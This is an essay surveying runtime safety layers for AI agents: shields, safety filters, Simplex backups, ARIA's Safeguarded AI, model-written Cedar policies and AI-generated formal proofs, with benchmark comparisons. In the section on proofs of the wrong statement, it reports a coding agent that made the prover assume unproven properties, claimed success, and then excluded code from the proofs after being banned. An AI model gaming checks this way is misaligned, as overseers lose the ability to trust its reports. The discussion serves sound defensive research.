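Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Their shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because six more could enter before it closed again. Combining the specification with the model of the tank gave 602 states. They point out that the work of computing a shield depends on the rule and the simplified model, and that details of the system irrelevant to the rule don't add to that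 work. A language model with billions of parameters therefore doesn't need a larger shield than a small model does.

They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a breach in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. A less strict shield would allow some of these actions, which is safe only if the real environment is a different one.

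The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards. Correction works even with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list, and the shield takes the first safe option. A payments agent might rank "pay 75 now" first and "pay 70 now and 5 later" second. If only the second were safe, the supplier would get 70 immediately.

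### What a shield can cost

By Branwen's reasoning, a shield can never raise the best performance an agent could achieve. If the agent starts in W, the shield lowers that best performance only when every best strategy would at some point risk leaving W, because it never interferes with a strategy that avoids that risk. The company therefore gives up only value that it could not gain without risking a breach.

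Whether it should accept that risk depends on the stakes. Suppose the supplier offers a discount of 1.50 for paying the 75 today, and a shortfall in the account would cost 200. Let *q* be the probability that the debit goes out before new money arrives. Paying today gains 1.50 and loses 200 × *q* on average, so blocking the payment is better whenever *q* is above 0.75%. If a shortfall cost only 2, the threshold would be 75%, and an absolute rule would often be a mistake. This is a good reason to use verified envelopes for high-stakes actions rather than for everything an agent does.

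A stronger result covers agents that learn with the filter already in place. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider a "perfect" filter, which changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest safe set. They prove that an agent trained behind such a filter never breaks the rule, even during training, and that any learning method that would settle on a good strategy without the filter will still do so with it. They also show that if the agent's expected score is within some margin of the best possible score behind the filter, it is within the same margin of the score of the best agent that never breaks the rule. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent starts in a safe state and that the laws governing its surroundings don't change.

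Oh and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks: driving to a goal past obstacles, and circling quickly inside a wall. The standard method for computing an exact filter fails beyond about six continuous dimensions, and their benchmark has more than 40, so they tried two approximations. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, which reduced violations without eliminating them. The other simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allowed the action only if the car would stop safely. It produced no violations in five training runs on each task. Cars trained with either filter scored at least as well as unfiltered ones. On the circling task, cars with the stopping filter learned faster and scored clearly higher, probably because they wasted less of their training on crashes.

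A company that adds a filter to a finished language model keeps the safety guarantee, which applies to any agent whose actions go through the filter, but loses the performance guarantee, because the model didn't learn with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which controllers that didn't account for a filter kept attempting actions it blocked. Experiments would be needed to show how much performance a language-model agent loses this way.

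### Simplex and the simple backup

The stopping filter in those experiments resembles a much older design, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A Simplex system has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller as a backup, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Because engineers start from a backup controller they already trust, they don't have to compute the largest possible envelope. They first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

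*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting method but can't verify a much faster one. They run the fast one through a small verified component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The same component then checks that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one does the job, so the output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

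A flight-control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because it may be impossible to tell whether the command is right. Sha's solution is to check only whether the aircraft would remain recoverable afterwards. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the older 747's control laws. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second can handle.

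Sha notes that the proof about the sorting system holds for any fast component, even a person sorting by hand. This gives supporters of the envelope a good answer to Sutton. Martin had to rebuild his research program when better models made its workflow obsolete, but a company with a Simplex-style filter could change its language model every few months without repeating the proof, as long as each new model proposed actions through the same interface. The backup has to keep the system safe or make it safe, but it doesn't need to do what the advanced controller does, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex.

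W contains every state from which *some* strategy is certain to keep the system safe, but a Simplex monitor can rely only on states from which *its own* backup is certain to do so. If that backup is poor, the second set may be much smaller, and the monitor will interrupt the advanced controller more often than necessary. Engineers may also not know the exact boundary of the smaller set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that incomplete knowledge of this boundary limits how good the switching rule can be, and that approximate checks that need little computation become overcautious when the underlying safety certificates are restrictive. Some newer designs try to reduce the interruptions. In Neural Simplex, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reviews, the safe controller passes limited information back to the complex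 one so that it triggers fewer unnecessary handovers.

The payments account is an easy case because its backup, freezing all payments, keeps the account above its reserve from every state in W. A Simplex monitor would therefore set the same limit of 70. Software agents often have a harmless way to stop, which an aircraft in flight does not, so they suit the design better than many of the machines it was first developed for. An agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new system is an exception.

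Builders of learned agents have begun to adopt this pattern. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering and operations in which language-model agents propose actions, validated conventional programs serve as the trusted alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. A second copy of the language model would be a weaker check because identical copies tend to share the same faults. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where software faults common to every copy are the main worry and the established defence is to use components of different design. A short set of rules suits that defence because its design is very different from a language model's.

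### A record of saves in fighter aircraft

The best-known track record for this kind of layer comes from military aviation, where the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The complex, unverifiable component here is the pilot, who may be disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a working aircraft into terrain accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

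The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. According to AFRL, it uses GPS and a digital map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the terrain, and starts a recovery at the last instant. A pilot who is flying low on purpose can therefore continue until a collision is imminent. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, says the system activates without pilot input and that the pilot can override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* recounts a 2016 incident in which an F-16 pilot blacked out during a training manoeuvre and the system saved him by rolling the aircraft upright.

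AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. According to Air Combat Command, the analysis that won the Air Force's approval estimated that every dollar spent would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and Air Force technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026.

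All these figures come from the system's developers and operators, and a list of saves doesn't show how often the system failed to act or acted needlessly. The individual saves are still convincing, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has few other ways to survive. They show that a narrow automatic layer can prevent disasters while leaving a far more capable decision-maker in charge nearly all the time.

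Auto GCAS is weaker evidence for the value of mathematical proof, since the Air Force flight-tested the system before installing it across the fleet. Its hazard is also unusually easy to plan for because mountains don't move, whereas a fraudster who learns how a payments filter works can try to get around it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the British programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a much broader version of the envelope, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The account with one debit outstanding is a tiny world model. A world model for a power grid would be vast and would have to include uncertainty, so the proof might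 establish only that the probability of serious harm is below some limit. Unlike a proof about a BDI agent's choices, this proof is about outcomes, so it is only as reliable as the world model.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to put this into practice in a programme called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's original aim, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

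In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use its verification tools. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the necessary abilities now seemed likely to appear in frontier models anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to the tools themselves. It then made cybersecurity its main application and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects continued. By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely than before.

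ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which had disproved its assumption that dangerous models might not become openly available. An envelope protects an organisation that installs one, but it can't stop somebody else from running an open model without it. That is a serious problem for a plan to make all powerful AI safe, but a much smaller one for a company that wants its own agent to stop paying forged invoices. The change isn't a finding that verified envelopes fail, but it does mean the programme will produce less evidence than planned about envelopes around AI that controls physical systems.

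The programme continues, with £59 million of backing, and should end in late 2027. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call for proposals opened in September 2026. Its teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central group of testers will attack each verified system, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. HACMS, an American defence research programme, is a precedent for this kind of test. Ammann reports that its verified components, including the small operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

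Ammann's thesis keeps the Simplex pattern as a longer-term goal for physical systems: a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with one guarantee that covers all three. It also acknowledges Fisher's problem, that proof effort has historically scaled badly with system size. ARIA is betting that AI agents can now do much of that work. If they can, engineers will have less reason to keep the verified part small.

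## The case for letting models write the layer and provers check it

ARIA's bet that AI can take over proof work supports a third view of hand-written layers. In this view, a language model drafts the plans or rules, a prover or model checker tests them against a specification, and people decide whether the specification is right. People who expect learned agents to win and people who want a small envelope both tend to assume that a person writes the layer. If a learned model can write it instead, developers would not have to choose between authored and learned.

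Writing the rules has long been the weak point of rule-based AI. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the expert systems that boomed in the 1980s, which followed rules that engineers had collected from human specialists. One, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections as well as experts or better. But collecting rules by hand was so laborious that this "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became the main limit on the systems' practical use.

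The objection that nobody can write enough plans is much weaker if a model writes them. The earlier estimate of 45 working years for another 90,000 plans assumed an hour of human work on each. When a checker tests every plan against the same short specification, human effort depends on the length of the specification and hardly grows with the number of plans.

### What people still write

People write less of the system as designs change:

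| Design | People write | A model writes | What checks the model's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic BDI agent | every plan, and the specification | nothing | – |
| Model-written plans | the available actions, and the specification | the plans | a prover or model checker |
| Model-written rules | a policy in ordinary language | the formal rules | consistency checks and a second model |

The design in *Soteria* (2026) is close to the middle row. It verifies a structured plan before a language-model agent starts and enforces the plan while the agent runs.

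A proof can establish something different in the last row, because a prover can check whether a plan follows a formal rule but not whether that rule matches an English sentence.

### A BDI agent that asks a model for missing plans

Agiollo and Omicini found 62 works that use machine learning for planning in BDI agents or similar designs. In 51 of them, the learned component generates plans instead of selecting or repairing existing ones. Most of the plans are ordinary text, and only a few works produce the rigorous symbolic form that a checker such as AJPF needs. Agiollo and Omicini describe symbolic plan verification as still underdeveloped.

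*Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, by Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, uses a language model to produce symbolic plans in AgentSpeak, a BDI language. Normally, an AgentSpeak agent gives up on a goal if its library has no suitable plan. In this system, the agent instead sends the model a prompt describing the goal, the actions it can take, its current beliefs and how AgentSpeak works. The model replies in a fixed format, and a conventional parser turns the reply into plans and adds them to the library. The model may invent subgoals and beliefs, but not actions.

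The test agent has to reach "home" on a grid and can see only the neighbouring squares. Three plans are enough: stop if home is here, move to it if it is next to the agent, and otherwise move in a random free direction and try again. The last plan may contain a subgoal, "choose a random free direction", for which the agent has no plan either, in which case it queries the model again.

Each of four models got five attempts. GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, Claude 3.7 three times, DeepSeek V3 twice and Gemini 2.5 Pro once. Twenty runs of one small task with models from early 2025 are weak evidence of what current models can do. A more lasting result is that GPT-4.1 misused one of the agent's existing goals about once per run, judged by the goal's written description, and still got home. Getting home therefore wasn't evidence that the model had understood the programmer's concepts.

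Programmers still write the actions, the initial plans and a plain-language description of what each goal and belief means. No verifier checks the model's plans before they enter the library, and Ciatto and colleagues leave that to future work. Without that check, a proof about the original library stops applying as soon as the agent accepts a new plan. A filter on the agent's actions would still work, because the model can't add actions and the filter therefore covers everything the new plans do.

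The layer can also be generated without a language model. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) proposes deriving AgentSpeak plans automatically from goals stated in logic. This avoids the risk of a model misreading a description, but someone has to write the goals in logic.

### From a clinical policy to Cedar rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, hand over more of the work. Their pipeline starts from documents in ordinary language and ends with rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services in which each rule permits or forbids a kind of request. It has five steps:

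1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, a list of the actions that exist and the data that comes with each.
2. A language model, the generator, receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy documents, and drafts Cedar rules. Mondl and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro.
3. A "hard critic" made of conventional software looks for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, rules that contradict one another and rules that have no effect. It sends any errors back to the generator, which gets up to three retries.
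4. A "soft critic", here Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original documents. Its comments also go back to the generator.
5. Once the rules pass, a separate policy engine applies them to each tool call. The engine is outside the language model, so an attacker who hides instructions in a document can't talk it out of a rule. If the engine fails, it blocks the action.

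Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier created one with 88 rules, using GPT-5.2 to draft it and a hazard analysis to extend it. They then hand-coded checks for 23 of the rules, or 26%. Mondl and colleagues gave the same policy to their pipeline and replayed recorded runs of the agent through the resulting Cedar rules.

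| Recorded runs | Broke a hand-coded rule | Blocked by Cedar | Blocked, among runs that tried to write to a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, raw web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, structured tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks, structured tools and hand-coded checks | 0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial tasks, raw web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
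| Adversarial tasks, structured tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial tasks, structured tools and hand-coded checks | 0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

The rows with hand-coded checks are the best evidence that the Cedar rules have wider coverage. Those runs broke none of the 23 hand-coded rules, yet the Cedar rules flagged more than half of the ordinary runs and most of the adversarial ones. But with raw web requests, Cedar flagged fewer runs than the hand-coded rules did. The comparison also isn't purely between a person and a pipeline reading the same policy, because Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed additional restrictions from Hong and colleagues' own software, and one of these fired 280 times.

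The rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to write to a record, which is a poor result for a hospital that wants its records updated. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any write. A recorded run without that exchange fails at its first write, even if the write is sensible. An agent that knew about the rules might ask for confirmation and carry on, but replaying recorded runs can't test this. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not usefulness, and warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

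Four of the policy's eight sections produced no rules, including those on clinical reasoning and on refusing misuse. The pipeline's rules for the privacy section omit the instruction not to help re-identify patients. These provisions concern what the agent writes to people, and Cedar can only block tool calls.

Mondl and colleagues call the resulting policies formally verified, but this means less than it does for a BDI agent. AJPF checks an agent's program against a separate specification. Here the rules are themselves the specification, so the hard critic can establish only that they are well formed and consistent. One published rule is meant to stop the agent from fetching clinical data without naming a patient. It checks for a patient field with the value "null", so a request that omits the field would pass unless another component always fills it in. The hard critic's checks give no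 grounds for rejecting the rule, because it is valid Cedar, contradicts nothing and blocked 11 requests in the replay.

### How far the cost of proof has fallen

The evidence that proofs can take little labor is much stronger. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives the usual baseline, the seL4 operating-system kernel. By 2009, proving its 8,700 lines of code correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a person-day per line of code.

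Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system whose core has 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework, and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions. Even if both of them worked every day, they spent about 0.03 person-days per line, a sixteenth of the seL4 figure. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of definitions and proofs. A trusted program checked the proofs, so nobody had to inspect them.

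The comparison is rough because the two systems and their theorems differ. The xv6 theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will ever respond or that one program can't leak data to another. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also experts who designed the overall approach and typed 6,058 prompts. But the proofs had practical value, since the work found ten bugs in the xv6 core itself.

Maintenance also took less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proofs 26 times as the code changed, and a typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Martin advises developers to keep structure easy to remove, which suggests an objection to verified layers, but these short updates weaken it. If updating the proofs takes half an hour, a company can revise its layer nearly as often as it changes its model.

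Other results from 2026 point the same way:

- Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had coding agents write and verify security software. For one encryption component, six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work. Philipp puts the overall saving at 20 to 40 times and calls this single comparison illustrative.
- *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports about $140 of model use for a proof of roughly 2,000 lines.
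- *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) estimates an average saving of 71.1% in human proof effort, from a simulation in which people write the start of each proof and the system finishes it.
- By October, *RAIN* (2026) found that general-purpose coding agents already did very well on a set of theorems about software. Its specialised agent mainly made the proofs cheaper.

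These ratios are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The LessWrong post *please measure verification burden* says that estimates of human proof effort have always relied on anecdotes with enormous margins of error.

Agents still fail at some larger tasks. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) asked agents to write code for 43 multi-part software projects and prove that it met every specification. The best agent fully succeeded on 27. Ten were too hard for any of the agents, often because a property depended on several parts at once. A payments filter with six yes/no facts is far simpler than any operating system, and a model checker could already check it with little compute. Easier proofs would matter more for the software around the filter, such as the code that looks up approvals and sends every payment through the filter.

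### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) is impressed that OpenAI took 17 hours to check a 166-page mathematical proof by computer, a job Cook guessed would take people 132,800 hours. Cook suggests using the same tools to prove that security policies are consistent and achieve their purpose under stated assumptions. A reader replied that the bottleneck would then be whether anybody had written down the right thing.

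In Philipp's project, for example, an agent writing software for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, swapped two inputs when it calculated the encryption keys. Every proof passed because no specification mentioned the order of the inputs. The software appeared to connect to OpenSSH, an independent program, but the first encrypted message failed. In another case, an encoder was right only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. The proofs passed because they covered only crashes and similar errors, and only published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

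The model of the world can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model of the computer with an emulator and two processors, and found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, such as differences in the contents of the processor's registers at start-up. More seriously, their model assumed that a disk carries out requests in order, which the emulated disk didn't always do. They had to change the model and repair the proofs that depended on it.

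The payments agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company's policy says that payments over 100 need a manager's approval, and a model translates this as □((A pay ∧ B over limit) → B manager approved), where ∧ means "and". The agent then settles a bill for 150 with two payments of 75. A prover will certify the plan because neither payment is over the limit, even though the company meant the limit to apply to the whole bill.

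An agent that must pass a check may also find such gaps by itself. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some properties, it inserted commands that made the prover assume them, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. Ye and colleagues had to build defences against similar tricks into their benchmark. A model that drafts plans should therefore not be able to change the specification or the checker's settings.

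### Reading specifications becomes the scarce work

Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says, "AI makes proof abundant; formal methods must make trust abundant." People have far less to read, but they need to read it closely. The main xv6 theorem rests on an existing model of the processor and 4,627 lines of definitions, less than 0.4% of what the agents wrote. Anybody who wants to rely on the theorem has to understand those definitions or trust somebody who does.

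*Just Type It in Isabelle!* reports the same shift. Software checked the proofs, so the human reviewers concentrated on whether the statements and definitions matched those in the original mathematical paper. A paper written by AI needed more rounds of this review than one that a human expert wrote in a more formal style. Vague source documents make formal rules harder to review, which could be a problem for rules based on company policies.

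Careful reading isn't enough either. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their benchmark by hand and still missed errors, some of which an agent exposed by proving that no program could satisfy the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models translated planning problems into a formal language. Nearly all the translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Valid syntax was therefore weak evidence of correct meaning, though current models probably translate more accurately.

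Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified properties back into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. But if a language model does the translation, it may hide the mistake the reader is looking for. Checking concrete cases is safer. For example, a reviewer of the payments rule could test whether a supplier can ever receive more than 100 for one bill without a manager's approval, and the checker would return the run with two payments of 75. When proofs take little effort, reviewers can run hundreds of such checks, but somebody still has to think of them, and hazards that no one wrote down remain a problem.

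### Whether a model-written layer deserves the same trust

If AJPF proves that an agent's plans satisfy a property in the specification, such as never paying without believing that the payment is approved, the proof holds whether a programmer or a language model wrote the plans. Writing conditions by hand doesn't make a layer safe if the system can ignore them. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that puts hand-written conditions around each call to a language model and has the model try to repair any output that breaks them. If the repairs fail, the system can still return the original output. A model-written rule gives more protection if a policy engine always enforces it.

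A hand-written plan has an advantage on requirements that the specification leaves out. The programmer who wrote the four payments plans knew without being told that the agent shouldn't pay a bill twice or forward one supplier's prices to another. The plans respect many such requirements, even though the specification mentions only approval. A model may know these requirements too, but nobody can be sure that it applied them, so the specification has to include more of them. Writing and reading these extra rules offsets some of the labour saved by having the model write the plans.

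A model that writes both the decision layer and the rules used to check it can make the same mistake in both. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can base them on the same wrong assumption, so the tests pass anyway. In the clinical example, one model drafted the policy, another translated it and a third judged the translation. Using different models helps, but models trained on similar text may misread the policy in the same way.

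People also learn from writing specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one xv6 bug because the specification of a command looked odd. Under that specification, a request to stop process zero would kill some future process as soon as it started. This behavior broke none of their rules for the system's core, and they noticed it only because they were thinking about what the command should do. A manager who approves several hundred generated rules in an afternoon is unlikely to notice a similar problem, and would then be the layer's author only in name.

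How much of the work to delegate to a model should depend on the part of the layer. The rule "Never pay without approval" is one line long, so having a model write it saves a company almost no labour, and a mistake there undermines every proof that relies on it. Models save far more labour on plans and proofs, where a checker can catch many of their errors, and on long policies like the clinical one, where hand-coding stopped at 23 of 88 rules.

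## How hand-written systems have fared against learned ones in coding, games, planning and driving

A decision layer, whether written by a person or a model, has to compete with agents that work without one. Researchers have compared hand-written and learned systems on shared tests in four fields: fixing software faults, playing the dungeon game NetHack, solving formal planning problems, and driving. If Sutton is right, hand-written systems should lead at first and lose once learned systems have enough computation. Learned systems overtook hand-written ones quickly in coding and by a narrow margin in planning. The best driving planners now combine both approaches, and the NetHack results are inconclusive for current models.

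### Agentless and the coding agents that overtook it

SWE-bench is a collection of real faults and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A system receives the written report and the project's code, and it succeeds if its changes pass a set of tests. In July 2024, the best open-source result on a 300-task version came from a program in which the language model never decided what to do next. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, had written the whole sequence by hand:

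1. The model reads the report and a tree of the project's files, and lists the files most likely to need changes. A text-similarity search adds others.
2. The model narrows these files down to particular classes and functions, then to the places to edit.
3. It drafts several patches for those places.
4. It writes tests that should reproduce the fault. Ordinary code runs them along with the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the best one.

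Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 faults (32%) at a cost of $0.70 each. Xia and colleagues argued that agents of the time often misused their tools, rarely recognised their own mistakes, and could take 30 or 40 turns on one fault. Other results from that generation of models support their argument. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks. Agentless did best of the open-source harnesses tested with GPT-4o, fixing 33.2%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports GPT-4o scores ranging from 23.2% with SWE-agent, in which the model chooses its own commands, to 38.8% with Agentless.

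This advantage didn't last. Anthropic built a harness for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that gave the model as much control as possible. In the survey's figures, DeepSeek V3 fixed 42.0% of the faults with Agentless, while the later V3.2 fixed 70.0% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that leaves most decisions to the model. The model also improved between those two runs, so the change of harness may not explain the whole gain.

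*OmniCode* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it tests both designs with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. SWE-agent beat Aider, which *OmniCode* classes as a pipeline, in most programming languages and types of task. Aider stayed competitive on simpler tasks that needed less trial and error. Aider and Agentless are different systems, so this result doesn't date the reversal exactly, but it suggests that agents had overtaken pipelines by the 2025 generation of models.

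*Kimi-Dev* (2025) explains that fixed workflows adapt poorly when a task takes several rounds of changes. It also found that first training a model on Agentless-style steps made its later training as an agent more stable and efficient. The hand-made structure remained useful in training, much as Brooks would have expected, after it had stopped being the best way to run the system.

According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 was solving 97.0% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, using only a command line. Vals AI has retired the test because scores can hardly rise further. The Agentless pipeline has also lost its price advantage. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 96.4% at $0.10 per task, a seventh of what Agentless cost two years earlier on a smaller set of tasks that were easier to fail.

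There is some reason to doubt the absolute scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks or answers in training. It recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. These flaws inflate or obscure progress over time. They matter less to a comparison like *OmniCode*'s, because a model that has already seen an answer has that advantage under either harness.

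Elaborate commercial harnesses have also scored below the minimal mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested the two best models on 53 tasks, three times with each harness. Both models solved 75.5% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% with OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The sample is small, so the safest reading is that the vendors' extra structure did not help.

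Some hand-written structure still helps. *XFlow* (2026) turns good practice, such as running the relevant tests, into a protocol that a program enforces, because a model prompted to follow it may stop during a long task. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 79.8%, or about 12 more tasks out of 500. Rodionov's restart script worked similarly.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) found larger gains on ProgramBench, where agents study a finished program by running it and then write their own version. Working alone, an agent rebuilding the data tool jq ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With a harness that gave parts of the job to specialised helper agents, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. In another case, the agent with the minimal harness examined the original only three times before it started writing, and the richer harness made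 it examine the original more. These examples are hand-picked, and one richer configuration took 43% more steps than the minimal harness, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

### NetHack after the 2021 challenge

NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game, offers more than 200 actions, and can last 100,000 steps. In a NetHack competition at the NeurIPS 2021 conference, entrants could either train an agent or program one by hand. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that the hand-written bots won by a large margin and that no agent came close to finishing the game. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) report in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that the hand-written bots' median score was more than four times that of the trained agents.

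The winner, AutoAscend, resembles a BDI program. *LuckyMera* (2023) describes it as choosing by priority among a set of strategies, each of which combines many actions to handle one kind of behaviour. An older hand-written bot, BotHack, had even won the game, but mostly through an exploit that no longer works, which shows how a written plan can depend on details of the world that later change.

Piterbarg and colleagues tried to close the gap with learning. They modified AutoAscend to record which strategy it was following at each moment, then trained neural networks on the recordings. The resulting agent's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier neural agents when it learned only from recordings, and 25% higher when it also learned by playing. It still trailed the best hand-written bots, and they concluded that scaling alone would not close the gap. So the best purely neural player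 in 2023 had learned much of its skill from a hand-written one. However, Sutton did not say when learned systems would overtake hand-written ones, and the networks of 2023 were small by current standards.

Language-model agents have since played the game, but researchers now score them differently. The competition compared points, while a newer benchmark called BALROG measures progress, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains. BALROG uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player who has reached a given dungeon level and experience level is to win. A new character on the first floor scores 0% and a win scores 100%. A bot's points from 2021 can't be converted into this measure without records of its games.

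The samples are also small. *AutoMem* (2026) follows BALROG's default of five NetHack games, which leaves a lot to luck because every dungeon is different. Its player is Qwen2.5-32B, a modest open model, while two versions of Claude Opus oversee the design of its memory and its training. It therefore tests whether a strong model can build useful structure around a weak one more than it tests how well the strongest models play. A fair comparison would require AutoAscend and a current frontier model to play the same dungeons under the same scoring. The 2023 result favours the hand-written bot but is too old to show which would win now.

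### Classical planners against language models

A classical planner receives a formal description of a problem and searches for a sequence of actions that solves it. The description might state that a truck can carry packages between connected cities, that one package is in Paris, and that it has to reach London. People write the description and the search method, but the planner finds the plan, so it is much less hand-written than a plan library. Sutton counts search as a general method, so comparing classical planners with learned ones means comparing his two favoured methods, search and learning.

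Early language models did very poorly at planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested how much newer models had improved, with results for models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including block-restacking tasks with up to 477 blocks. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task, and the language models had to write out a full plan without using any tools. In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which removes hints for a language model but makes no difference to a classical planner.

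| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical, a common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical, won a 2023 competition track) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical, won a 2023 competition track) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

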